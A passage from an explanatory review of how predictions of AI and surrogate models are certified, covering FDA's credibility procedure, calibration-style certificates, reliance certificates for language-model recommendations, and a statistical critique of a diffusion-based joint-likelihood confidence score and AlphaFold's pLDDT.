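where x̄ is the training average. Developers often place a chemical outside the domain if h exceeds 3(k+1)/n, where k is the number of inputs. Suppose a model predicts fish toxicity from how readily a chemical dissolves in fat, on a logarithmic scale, and its 50 training chemicals have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The limit is then 0.12, and a chemical is outside the domain if its value is more than about 2.2 away from 3.

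A chemical well inside this range can still get a very wrong prediction. One that reacts with proteins may be far more toxic than its solubility in fat suggests, and h doesn't depend on reactivity. The fifth principle helps here because developers who know that the model works for chemicals that disrupt cell membranes can exclude reactive ones in writing.

In 2023 the OECD added a framework for assessing individual predictions as well as models. An assessor checks that the input was correct, that the chemical is within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that the result suits the regulatory purpose. For biology, *AI for Biologists* (2026) proposes a broader domain, the knowledge boundary, which covers tasks and conditions as well as inputs. The review links this boundary to a model's data, architecture, training, evaluation and post-analysis, and presents standardised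 descriptions of model limits for researchers and the AI agents that run models for them.

### Sending a trial participant home

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a procedure for AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The proposal, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is a non-binding draft from January 2025 and excludes drug discovery. FDA's entry in the government's index of guidance still described it as a draft in late July 2026. While it remained a draft, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued ten joint principles for drug developers, which include a risk-based approach over the whole life of a product (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*).

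The main ideas behind FDA's first three steps come from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for physics-based models of medical devices. V&V stands for verification and validation. Verification checks that software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. Dovelos's checker verifies one solution very strictly, but validation would require comparing that solution with living tissue.

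FDA illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in a clinic after the dose, although some were at low risk. The sponsor, the company that runs the trial, now wants a model to select participants who can go home. The seven steps are:

1. Define the question. Which participants are at low risk and don't need inpatient monitoring?
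2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope. The model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else determines who goes home.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence relative to other evidence with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high.
4. Plan how to establish credibility. The sponsor describes the model, its data and its training, and plans a test on independent data, for example from a different trial. A riskier model needs stricter criteria and more detail.
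5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it isn't, the sponsor can add other evidence so that the model has less influence, test it more rigorously or add development data, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the use.

FDA takes the example only as far as step 3 and doesn't set a numerical criterion. Suppose the sponsor and FDA agree that at most 1% of participants sent home may have the reaction. By the same binomial calculation as for a false-pass rate, the sponsor can support this limit with 95% confidence if the model marks 299 independent test participants as low-risk and none of them has the reaction. If one does, the sponsor needs 473 participants marked as low-risk. The calculation can't determine whether 1% is acceptable for a life-threatening reaction. Under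 the procedure, someone must make that judgement explicitly and document it.

The judgements in step 3 are also open to dispute. In FDA's second example, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. Because of the sample, FDA rates the model's influence as low and its risk as medium, even though a wrong volume could have serious consequences. Sampling should catch a batch filled wrongly throughout, but it will usually miss a single underfilled vial, for which the AI system may be the only check. Someone concerned with individual vials could reasonably rate the influence higher.

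### What a thermometer's certificate records

Calibration laboratories use an even more standardised format. Suppose a customer's thermometer reads 80.06 °C in a bath that the laboratory's reference thermometer measures at 80.00 °C. The certificate gives the correction, −0.06 °C, and its uncertainty, for example ±0.03 °C at roughly 95% confidence. It also records the method, the test conditions and the reference used.

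The reference thermometer has its own certificate, based on calibration against a better reference, and the chain continues up to a national standard. A measurement is traceable if this chain of calibrations is unbroken and documented, including the uncertainty each one adds.

A car surrogate could have a similar chain, from the surrogate to the simulation to the wind tunnel. Suppose the standard uncertainty in the drag coefficient is 0.003 for the first link and 0.004 for the second. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. An issuer who reported only the surrogate's agreement with the simulation would understate the uncertainty by 40%.

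The calibration format used for instruments is easy to apply to surrogates, but surrogates lack the physical regularity that makes a few test points sufficient for an instrument. A thermometer responds to one main quantity and its correction changes smoothly, so a laboratory that tests it at 60 °C and 80 °C can infer a good deal about its correction at 70 °C. But a car's shape has hundreds of dimensions, and few new shapes lie between two tested ones.

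### A signed score with a date

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, adapt the calibration certificate to AI models. They combine three measures into one compliance score: how well the model ranks cases, how much its predictions depend on the declared features, and how stable they are when the inputs are disturbed. The certificate identifies the model and the test data, and records the three estimates, their covariances, the combined score, its interval and the method, down to the random seed. It also carries a digital signature and a deadline for repeating the measurement. By contrast, ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for calibration laboratories, allows them to recommend a recalibration interval only if the customer has agreed.

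In the worked example, a simulated AI agent is checked before and after each action. Sokolov and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes, 492 of them with planted faults. They trained a model for each check on 700 episodes and evaluated both models on the other 300. The scores were 0.937 and 0.862, and their product is 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. If a policy requires at least 0.75, the action may proceed because the whole interval is above that minimum. A minimum of 0.80 falls inside the interval, so the decision goes to someone else.

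Both scores come from the same 300 episodes, so their errors are correlated. Treating them as independent gives an interval from 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% too narrow. A policy with a limit of 0.77 would pass an action that the correct interval leaves undecided. In a separate simulation with known true scores, the correct 95% intervals contained the true score in 94.1–97.1% of runs, depending on the scenario. Intervals that assumed independence contained it in 80.2–99.8% of runs.

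The statistics are careful, but the interval covers only the uncertainty from a finite test sample. When Sokolov and colleagues disturbed the inputs in a different way, a curve-based version of the combined score rose by between 1.1 and 3.4 interval widths in every case. Two honest issuers could therefore sign non-overlapping intervals for the same model. This is a good reason to record the type of disturbance, as the certificate does, and not to treat the score as a fixed property of the model. The signature shows who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. Sokolov and colleagues don't test whether models with higher scores lead to fewer bad decisions, and their policy limits are illustrative.

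### Certifying the reasons

A model can pass every accuracy test for the wrong reasons. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) therefore proposes a certificate that covers a model's explanations as well as its predictions. It defines the competence envelope as the set of operating conditions in which a prediction guarantee and an explanation guarantee both hold. The prediction guarantee limits error or ensures coverage, and the explanation guarantee limits how far the model's explanation, for example its sensitivity to each input, departs from a reference profile. The paper considers four stresses that can shrink the envelope: changing data, scarce data, contaminated data and limited computing resources.

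Their main argument uses two models with the scores s(x) and

s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x),

where v is an input that equals zero in all the certification data, such as a sensor channel that is silent in normal conditions. On those data the models make identical predictions, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage. In use, v sometimes equals 1, and the extra term W flips some of the second model's predictions. No test based only on predictions for the certification data can tell the models apart better than chance, while anyone who can read the weights will see W. The result also holds approximately if v varies a little. In a numerical check with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 for v, coverage differed by less than 0.005 between the models, and the gap in the explanation measure stayed near 0.4.

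The proof is sound, but it supports the proposed remedy less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Someone who finds W still has to know whether v matters in reality. If it does, the model that ignores v may be the worse one. The choice of reference profile settles this question in advance, and somebody has to justify that choice. A simple domain check, which doesn't require the weights, would also flag any input with v = 1, because the certification data contain none. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover monitors with access to the new data.

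Two of their headline results come from a monitor of this kind, which uses only unlabelled inputs. On texts about climate, its warnings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's error up to six years ahead, and withholding answers when it gave a warning reduced the error by 28%. These figures are good evidence for monitoring the inputs, but they provide little evidence about whether an explanation certificate would have helped.

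### Asking the same question in other words

Some recommendations have no ground truth at all. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for a language model's choice between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The procedure has four tiers:

- Ask the identical question ten more times.
- Rephrase it without changing the decision, for example by swapping the options or asking which is worse.
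- Ask about eight narrower cases, such as engineering students.
- Ask about eight broader or related cases, such as high-school students.

A recommendation fails a tier if it is reversed even once. If it fails either of the first two tiers, it gets "No Warrant". It gets "Conditional Warrant" if the first reversal comes in a narrower case, and "Basic Warrant" if reversals come only in a broader or related case. A recommendation that passes every tier gets "Strong Warrant".

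Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models. The share with No Warrant ranged from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 81% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The certificate often did not match the models' stated confidence. Two models gave 100% confidence in their answer on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both reversed that answer in the first two tiers.

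The first tier is strict. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, has only a 60% chance of giving it ten times in a row. The certificate also records the number of reversals, so users can distinguish a model that occasionally slips from one that answers at random.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so Vardi and Sedoc compared the categories with human judgements. People who answered the same questions tended to agree more with each other when the category was higher. The rank correlations were 0.37 to 0.59 for six models and a non-significant 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. On 40 further questions, whose categories were set in advance by or with domain experts, the certificate matched the category exactly for 30% to 60% of them, depending on the model. Where the experts had a preferred answer and the certificate gave any category above No Warrant,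 the model always agreed with the experts. This is encouraging, but a model with a stable prejudice could still receive Strong Warrant for a bad recommendation. A limited set of questions can also miss a reversal and so overstate the support.

### What people do with stated uncertainty

A documented judgement is useful only if the people who receive it act on it sensibly. Vardi and Sedoc summarise research on automation showing that people may trust a system beyond its abilities or abandon it after seeing it make a mistake. Where a person works with the model, FDA recommends that sponsors evaluate how the two perform together.

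Showing people a model's confidence doesn't always make their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had participants predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model. When participants saw the model's confidence in each case, they relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their final predictions didn't become more accurate, probably because they knew little that the model didn't. Someone who learns that a prediction is doubtful needs another source of information to improve on it, and the car engineer has one because she can run the simulation.

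The evidence is somewhat better for prediction sets, which list several possible answers instead of one. In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. A conformal set grows when the model is uncertain, so its size also indicates how hard the case is. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results for image labelling. On easy images, the sets were no better than the model's single top prediction and sometimes worse. They helped with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

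Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found that people can do better when they must choose from the set than when they may overrule it, which suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding when to overrule it. All of these experiments used classification tasks with a short list of answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about how an engineer would use an error band around a pressure field. The new certificate formats need their own trials. Vardi and Sedoc, for example, never showed their certificates to the participants, so their results can't establish whether the certificates improve decisions.

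### A complete file and a wrong prediction

The main objection to the fourth position is that paperwork can take the place of accuracy. A sponsor can fully document the architecture, data and training of a model that predicts badly. The sponsor can also narrow the stated use until the model passes, knowing that customers will apply it more widely. The documentation may even do harm by making a weak model look verified.

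*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines the numbers in papers written by AI research agents, and treats traceability and accuracy as separate qualities. An automated checker could certify 23% of the claims in a held-out sample as traceable to the run that produced them, with a precision above 90%. A traceable number can still be wrong if the experiment behind it was flawed. Most of the claims that the checker couldn't certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate was poor evidence that a number was wrong.

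Defenders can reply that a proper file must contain accuracy results. The OECD's fourth principle requires measures of predictive power, and the FDA's fourth step includes a test on independent data. The file also helps outsiders find mistakes they couldn't detect from an accuracy figure alone, such as an overlap between training and test data.

A file is harder to treat as a formality if it states what would count as failure. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), recommends that suppliers of clinical AI make three testable promises, covering the reliability of the stated probabilities, performance across patient groups, and safe behaviour on unfamiliar data. Each promise specifies the evidence required, who verifies it, and what counts as a breach, such as a statistically significant rise in calibration error. The hospital can suspend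 the model after a breach. Kelly illustrates the scheme with a vignette rather than testing it in a trial, and concedes that many of the measures have no accepted threshold.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers can't earn trust by vouching for their own models, and that certification needs an evaluator without a conflict of interest and continuing evidence of real-world performance. An outside evaluator could reject a stated use that the sponsor has narrowed to make certification easier, but this helps only if the sponsor can't hire a more lenient evaluator.

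The reply succeeds for files that contain a result that could have gone against the issuer. Even a thorough description of the model's architecture does not meet that condition. For Drug A, the issuer could meet it by fixing a 1% limit in advance and testing it on 299 low-risk participants from another trial, where a single reaction would block the claim.

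## How far a correlation is from a guarantee

Raonić and colleagues use a joint-likelihood score to estimate how typical an input and its prediction are of the training data, and they support the score with a short derivation and experiments. The experiments show that the score can rank predictions, but a certificate must also limit how often, or by how much, a prediction that passes can be wrong. The derivation provides no such limit, and the experiments' error rates hold only while the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same.

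### The derivation, line by line

The argument assumes that the surrogate's average loss over the training distribution is at most a small number ε. It takes a constant α between 0 and 1 and proceeds in five steps:

1. Let B be the set of cases whose loss is above ε^α, and let A be the set of cases whose loss multiplied by the density p(x, y) is above ε^α.
2. Assume that the density never exceeds 1. Multiplying by it then can't increase a loss, so every case in A is also in B.
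3. Because the average loss is at most ε, the probability of B is at most ε^(1−α), and so is the probability of A.
4. Outside A, loss times density is at most ε^α. Dividing by the density and taking logarithms gives log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x, y).
5. The user doesn't know y, so replace it with y_pred. Outside B the two are close, and if the log density changes smoothly, the replacement adds only a small correction.

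Each step follows from the assumptions, but the assumption in step 2 is false for these data. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length 0.01 has a density of 100. Raonić and colleagues report log-likelihoods of 19.78 for one wave prediction that passed and 16.12 for one that failed, which correspond to densities of about 390 million and 10 million. Their plots show wave scores between roughly 14 and 24, and scores for one family of Navier–Stokes flows between 30 and 38.

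Even if the assumption were true, the likelihood would contribute nothing, because step 3 already limits the loss to ε^α for every case outside B, and step 5 uses only those cases. Step 4 divides this limit by the density, which loosens it when the density is below 1. In the earlier example with ε = 0.0001 and α = ½, step 3 limits the loss to 0.01 in at least 99% of cases. For a case with a density of 0.2, step 4 raises this limit to 0.05, so a user would have a tighter limit by ignoring the likelihood.

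Letting the density go up to some larger number M repairs the argument, but the likelihood p of the individual case then adds nothing to the bound. The same reasoning gives ℓ ≤ ε^α/p with a probability of at least 1 − M·ε^(1−α). But ℓ ≤ ε^α/M holds with at least the same probability, and this bound is at least as tight because p is at most M. The lower bound on the probability also becomes useless. If M is 390 million and α is ½, it is above zero only when the average loss is below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

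The probability in step 3 is also a share of cases from the training distribution. If an engineer trains a surrogate on ordinary cars and applies it to an SUV, the SUV may belong to the exceptional 1%, or to a region where the training distribution has no probability. The derivation puts no limit on the error in either case, so it gives no guarantee for the out-of-distribution inputs that the score is meant to catch.

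Two further assumptions fail in the experiments. For the wave equation, the initial state determines the answer exactly, so the true pairs lie on a thin surface and have no ordinary density, let alone a smooth one. In the Navier–Stokes mixture, the surrogate had large errors on the Sines flows even though they were part of its training data, so its average loss over the training distribution can't have been very small. This argument therefore can't explain why the score did best against its rivals in that experiment.

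Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic, write that it "may not hold exactly", and list assumptions that may fail in practice. They are less careful in the appendix, where they write that the final formula "clearly demonstrates that the loss is controlled" with very high probability.

A different argument explains the correlation better. Suppose the correct answer is g(x), and the diffusion model has learned a version of the data blurred by Gaussian noise of width σ. Then

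log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) − |y_pred − g(x)|²/(2σ²) + constant.

The second term is proportional to the squared error, so the score falls as the error grows. But this holds only if the diffusion model has learned g more accurately than the surrogate has at the input where the user doubts the surrogate. The two networks learn from the same pairs. If both have learned the same wrong answer for an unfamiliar input, the formula uses the wrong g, and the prediction gets a good score. No theorem rules this out, so the case for the score depends on measured error rates.

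### What the published error rates mean

Raonić and colleagues include two rates labelled "FPR" and "FDR" in their main results, but the numbers don't fit the usual definitions of those terms. What follows is an inference from the printed figures.

A "false positive" in these results is a prediction that passes with a large error. A false-positive rate is normally a share of the truly negative cases, but the rate here is a share of all test cases. For the wave equation, the accuracy of 0.855, the "FPR" of 0.040 and the "FNR" of 0.105 add up to exactly 1. The same is true in 22 of the 24 appendix rows that give these rates for individual settings, and the other two look like misprints.

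The "FDR" has the same numerator and a smaller divisor. Dividing one rate by the other reveals the size of the group behind that divisor. For the tumour scans, the group is 29–30% of all cases for each of the five diffusion-based scores, even though their "FPR" varies from 0.077 to 0.169. The number of passed predictions would change from score to score, whereas the number of predictions with large errors depends on the surrogate and stays the same. The "FDR" is therefore almost certainly the miss rate. (The figures for the trained classifier don't follow this pattern.)

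This undermines some of the evidence that Raonić and colleagues offer for their inequality. They note that the "FDR" is on average three times the "FPR", and take this as a sign that the error can be low even when the likelihood is low, as the inequality allows. But in each experiment the ratio of the two rates is just the number of test cases divided by the number of large errors. The ratio is close to three for the wave equation, the Navier–Stokes mixture and the tumour scans, where 30–38% of the test cases had large errors, and about 1.4 for humidity, where about three quarters did.

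The paper doesn't report the false-pass rate, but it can be calculated from the two rates. Of 1,000 wave predictions, 40 pass with a large error. These are 12.6% of all large errors, so there are about 317 large errors, and the score stops 277 of them. It also stops 105 accurate predictions and passes the remaining 578. Of the 618 that pass, 40 have large errors, or 6.5%.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Cases with large errors | Miss rate | False-pass rate |
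|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.855 | 32% | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| Navier–Stokes mixture | 0.947 | 38% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Humidity | 0.956 | 74% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Brain tumours | 0.743 | 30% | 25.3% | 13% |

The third and last columns are approximate because the published rates are rounded. The table leaves out the other Navier–Stokes experiment because its misses are too rare for the calculation to work.

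Humidity has the highest accuracy in the table, at 0.956, and an AUROC of 0.992, but its false-pass rate is nearly the worst. About three quarters of the test forecasts had large errors, so most of the score's accuracy came from stopping them, and relatively few good forecasts were left to pass. About one in eight of the forecasts that passed was bad, which the accuracy and AUROC don't show.

The joint likelihood compares better with its closest alternatives on miss rate than on accuracy. On the wave equation, one alternative was more accurate (0.892 against 0.855) but missed 22.0% of the large errors, compared with 12.6% for the joint likelihood. Part of this difference comes from the cut-off, since the alternative also had a slightly higher AUROC and could presumably have missed fewer large errors with a stricter cut-off.

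### More hard cases, same AUROC

The false-pass rate depends on how many hard cases the user meets. If h is the share of predictions with a large error, m is the miss rate and f is the share of accurate predictions that the score stops, then

false-pass rate = m·h / (m·h + (1 − f)·(1 − h)).

For the wave equation, m is 0.126 and f is 105/683, or 0.154. With h at 32%, the formula gives a false-pass rate of about 6.5%, as before. If the user moves on to rougher initial states, 60% of the predictions might have large errors. If m and f stay the same, 76 of every 1,000 predictions would then pass with a large error and 339 would pass with a small one, for a false-pass rate of 18%. If only 5% of predictions had large errors, the rate would be 0.8%.

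The AUROC would be the same in all of these settings because it compares one randomly chosen bad prediction with one randomly chosen good one, regardless of how many there are of each. This makes it convenient for comparing scores but a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a prediction that has passed.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a strict cut-off will exclude every bad prediction. Suppose 99% of the bad predictions score worse than every good prediction, and the other 1% score better than every good prediction. The AUROC is 0.99, but however strict the cut-off, if any predictions pass, some of that 1% will be among them.

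In practice, m and f will probably change along with h, as they did for brain scans. The cut-off was strictest on the type of scan used in training, where the surrogate was already reliable. Only 0.3% of all predictions there passed with a large error, but another 32.2% were rejected despite being accurate. On the second type of MRI scan, which was unfamiliar to the surrogate, 14.3% of all predictions passed with a large error.

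### When the score runs backwards

Raonić and colleagues found that the score could favour bad predictions in two experiments, both well documented in their appendix. These experiments are the best evidence that a correlation found on one problem doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

The first involves CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Raonić and colleagues trained a classifier and a diffusion model on it, then gave both photographs of house numbers. The classifier can only answer with one of its ten classes, so it was wrong every time. Yet the house numbers generally had higher joint likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 test images. Even among the ten familiar classes, joint likelihood showed no clear relation to accuracy, and the class with the highest accuracy had the lowest median likelihood.

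This probably happens because simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. A pixel in a plain area is easy to predict from its neighbours, so it adds to the log density. If 1,000 plain pixels add 0.1 each, their total of 100 would outweigh a penalty of 50 for an unfamiliar digit in the middle. The method made this worse by entering the predicted class as an extra image layer with the same value at all 1,024 pixels.

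Raonić and colleagues reduced the problem by filling that layer at random, in proportion to the classifier's probabilities, so that an unsure classifier produces a noisy layer. The house numbers no longer scored higher, but the two groups' scores still clearly overlapped. The separation improved when they compared the house numbers only with CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly and with at least 90% confidence. This leaves out the familiar images that are hardest to tell apart from the house numbers.

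The second reversal is more worrying because it would have led a clinic to trust predictions that missed tumours and send accurate ones for review. When Raonić and colleagues trained the diffusion model without added noise in the background of the scans, many of the highest scores went to predictions that had missed a visible tumour altogether. Most pixels in a tumour mask are blank, so a completely blank mask looks very typical. The predictions with low scores, which would have been held back, were mostly accurate.

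Adding noise fixed the direction of the score, but Raonić and colleagues knew it needed fixing because they had the correct masks. The score alone doesn't show which way round it is. The same bias towards simplicity also occurs outside images, in complexes of proteins and small molecules. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) adds eighteen measurements of the diffusion path to the likelihood to get around it. The combined measure predicted the error profiles of separate models that estimate how strongly the molecules bind. That paper, too, proposes its measure as a "certificate", in this case for benchmark datasets.

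### Where the cut-off comes from

The standard rule uses only the scores of some cases from the training distribution, so it roughly fixes how many familiar cases the score will reject. It doesn't limit how many bad predictions will pass in a new setting, because it uses no information about errors there.

Raonić and colleagues describe these cases in one place as samples from the training distribution and in another as a subset of the training set. If they come from the training set, both networks have already seen them, so the surrogate's errors on them will tend to be too small and the diffusion model's likelihoods too high. The cut-off would then be stricter than intended. That is safer than one that is too loose, but the expected share of false alarms would be wrong.

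Scores also aren't comparable between surrogate designs, so an issuer who switches to a different design has to set a new cut-off, even if the diffusion model stays the same. The results don't show whether retraining the same design on more data would also require a new cut-off, so it would be unwise to assume that the old one still works.

For the brain scans, the selection used the test data. In one analysis, the cut-off is the median score of the held-out scans of the familiar type, which are among the scans in the results. In another, Raonić and colleagues tried three cut-offs on the test scans and reported the one with the most balanced performance:

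| Cut-off (standard deviations below the median) | All predictions that pass with a large error | All predictions stopped despite a small error | Completely wrong predictions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 30.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.25 (reported) | 7.7% | 18.0% | 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 61.1% |

With only three options, choosing among them probably didn't inflate the results much. But the 74.3% was measured on the same scans used to choose the cut-off, so a hospital should expect a somewhat different figure on its own scans. The table also shows how much depends on the number of false alarms worth accepting to prevent one more missed tumour. Someone has to decide that number, because the score can't determine it.

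The Navier–Stokes score involved a similar choice. The surrogate can predict the final state directly or reach it in seven shorter steps, and Raonić and colleagues evaluate the stepwise prediction. Scoring only that prediction worked on the mixture, but when they trained on a milder version of the Sines flows, some predictions with a relative error above 20% passed. They therefore average the likelihoods of the stepwise and direct predictions, which is more cautious but means that the score is partly for a prediction the user doesn't use.

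### Unusual, unfamiliar or wrong

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize the whole practice of detecting unfamiliar data with a model trained only on familiar data, focusing mainly on image classifiers. Some detectors measure how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and that this mismatch causes errors that no better formula can remove.

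A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented the two almost identically. When it was tested on dogs, a standard distance-based detector of unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors based on uncertainty can also make the opposite error and flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar. A familiar photograph with several objects in it makes a classifier uncertain because more than one label is right. These detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

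More data doesn't help with this. As a classifier is trained on more pictures of cats and trucks, the uncertainty about its parameters shrinks towards zero, but it can still be given a picture of a dog.

The part of the argument that bears most on the joint likelihood concerns density. To decide whether x is unfamiliar, one would compare how probable it is under the unfamiliar distribution with how probable it is under the familiar one:

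p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x).

A density model trained on familiar data estimates only how likely a value is among familiar data, but detecting unfamiliar values also depends on how likely the value is among unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left scores every larger value as more likely to be unfamiliar, which happens to be the right order, so it detects unfamiliar values better than the perfect model, with an AUROC of about 0.92.

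Density also depends on how the quantity is expressed. Suppose two predicted values, 0.1 and 1, have densities of 2 and 0.5. If the issuer uses the natural logarithm of the quantity instead, each density is multiplied by the value, giving 0.2 and 0.5. The second prediction now has the better score, though neither prediction has changed. A change of units, such as from metres to millimetres, shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking.

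Raonić and colleagues answer part of this well. They judge their score by whether it finds large errors, so passing an unfamiliar input that is easy to predict counts as a success. Kozyra and Reinert frame the problem similarly, asking how a shift affects the deployed predictor. On the Navier–Stokes mixture, the score worked much better when it included the prediction. If the published rates are read as above, the likelihood of the input alone missed 52% of the large errors, four other scores computed from the input missed 98–99%, and the joint likelihood of the input and prediction missed 2.4%.

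However, the diffusion model's likelihood has the same kind of gap that Li and colleagues describe. To know how likely a prediction is to be wrong, the user needs to compare how common such a pair of input and prediction is among the surrogate's failures with how common it is among its successes. The diffusion model is trained only on correct pairs, without the surrogate, so it has no information about how this surrogate fails. A blank tumour mask gets a higher likelihood because it looks typical, but the likelihood doesn't account for the fact that the surrogate also produces a blank mask when it misses a tumour.

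Scoring the prediction as well as the input gives the user something much closer to what they want to know than a measure of how familiar the input is. How close depends on whether the surrogate's mistakes look different from correct answers. They did for the chaotic flows, but for the blank masks they did only after Raonić and colleagues changed the training.

### What calibration would add

Raonić and colleagues write that the cut-off could be set by a more formal method, such as conformal calibration, control of the "FPR" or temperature scaling, but they don't apply any of these.

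Temperature scaling adjusts a model's stated probabilities until they match observed frequencies. To use it here, someone would first have to convert the likelihood into a probability of being right, and the scaled probability would still carry no guarantee for a finite number of cases. Controlling the "FPR" as the paper computes it would be a weak guarantee, because the paper divides by the total number of cases. If only 3% of predictions had large errors, an issuer could pass every prediction and truthfully report an "FPR" of 3%.

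An upper limit on the false-pass rate, the share of passing predictions that are bad, is more useful than a correlation. Suppose the issuer of the wave surrogate fixes the cut-off, collects 1,000 independent test cases with known answers, and finds that 618 pass and 40 of those are bad. The binomial calculation used earlier for selective prediction gives an upper limit of about 8%, with 95% confidence. With 32 cases, the number Raonić and colleagues used to set their cut-off, about 20 would pass. If one of those were bad, the upper limit would be about 22%.

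Calibration would also have exposed both reversals. An issuer who tested the first tumour score on labelled scans would have found large errors among the best scores, and no useful cut-off would have met a strict limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the faulty derivation or on the diffusion model being accurate. With a bad score, the cut-off passes few predictions or none, which is inconvenient, but the guarantee still holds.

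Like the fitted error curve, calibration needs correct answers from the new setting, unless the issuer can show that the new cases resemble the old ones. It also can't improve the ranking. If a missed tumour and a correct mask get the same score, they will pass or fail together at every cut-off.

The limit also doesn't adjust to harder cases. The issuer in the wave example could publish the 8% in good faith, based on test cases of which 32% had large errors. If 60% of a customer's cases had large errors, about 18% of the passed predictions would be bad, but the limit on the certificate would still be 8%.

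## What confidence scores have delivered in scientific use

Scientists already rely on many confidence scores that correlate with accuracy but don't guarantee it. The best-known are those of AlphaFold, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts protein structures. DeepMind has published about 200 million of its predictions, with a confidence value for each part of each protein. A newer and much less established example is the confidence that language models output when they predict the result of an experiment. Researchers have compared both kinds of score with measured results.

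### A confidence value for each residue

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold predicts this shape and gives each residue a number from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), which estimates the residue's score on that test. The test requires the true structure for comparison. It takes the distances from one residue's central carbon atom to those of its neighbours, and counts how many the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å). A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction reproduces 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances at the four limits, or 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The residue's score is the average of these percentages, 82.5.

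AlphaFold learned to estimate this result from proteins with known structures. It therefore learned pLDDT from its own errors, whereas the joint-likelihood score comes from a model that is never given the surrogate's errors. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) note in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* that DeepMind found pLDDT was as likely to be too high as too low, and that its correlation with the true test result was about 0.76. pLDDT therefore accounts for just under 60% of the variation in accuracy.

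pLDDT covers less than a user might assume, because the test is local. Many proteins consist of several compact parts, called domains. If AlphaFold folds two domains correctly but sets them at the wrong angle to each other, most distances between neighbours are still right, and both domains deserve a high pLDDT. AlphaFold reports a separate value, the predicted aligned error, for the relative position of any two residues. Someone who looks only at pLDDT will miss it.

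pLDDT also does not account for molecules that bind to the protein and change its shape, such as a drug or a metal ion. Some proteins also switch between several shapes. A high pLDDT for one shape gives no information about the others, or about which one the protein takes under the conditions the user cares about.

### Predictions against crystals

Crystallographers usually determine a protein's structure by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein, calculating a map of its electron density, and fitting an atomic model to the map. They then deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. If a prediction differs from the deposited model, the deposited model could be wrong, and some researchers had argued that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate.

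Terwilliger and colleagues tested this with density maps recalculated from the diffraction data without the deposited models. They started with 215 structures from six months in 2021–22, all solved by a method that suggested they were relatively difficult, and kept the 102 with the best fit to the data. They had used AlphaFold predictions to build these maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited models.

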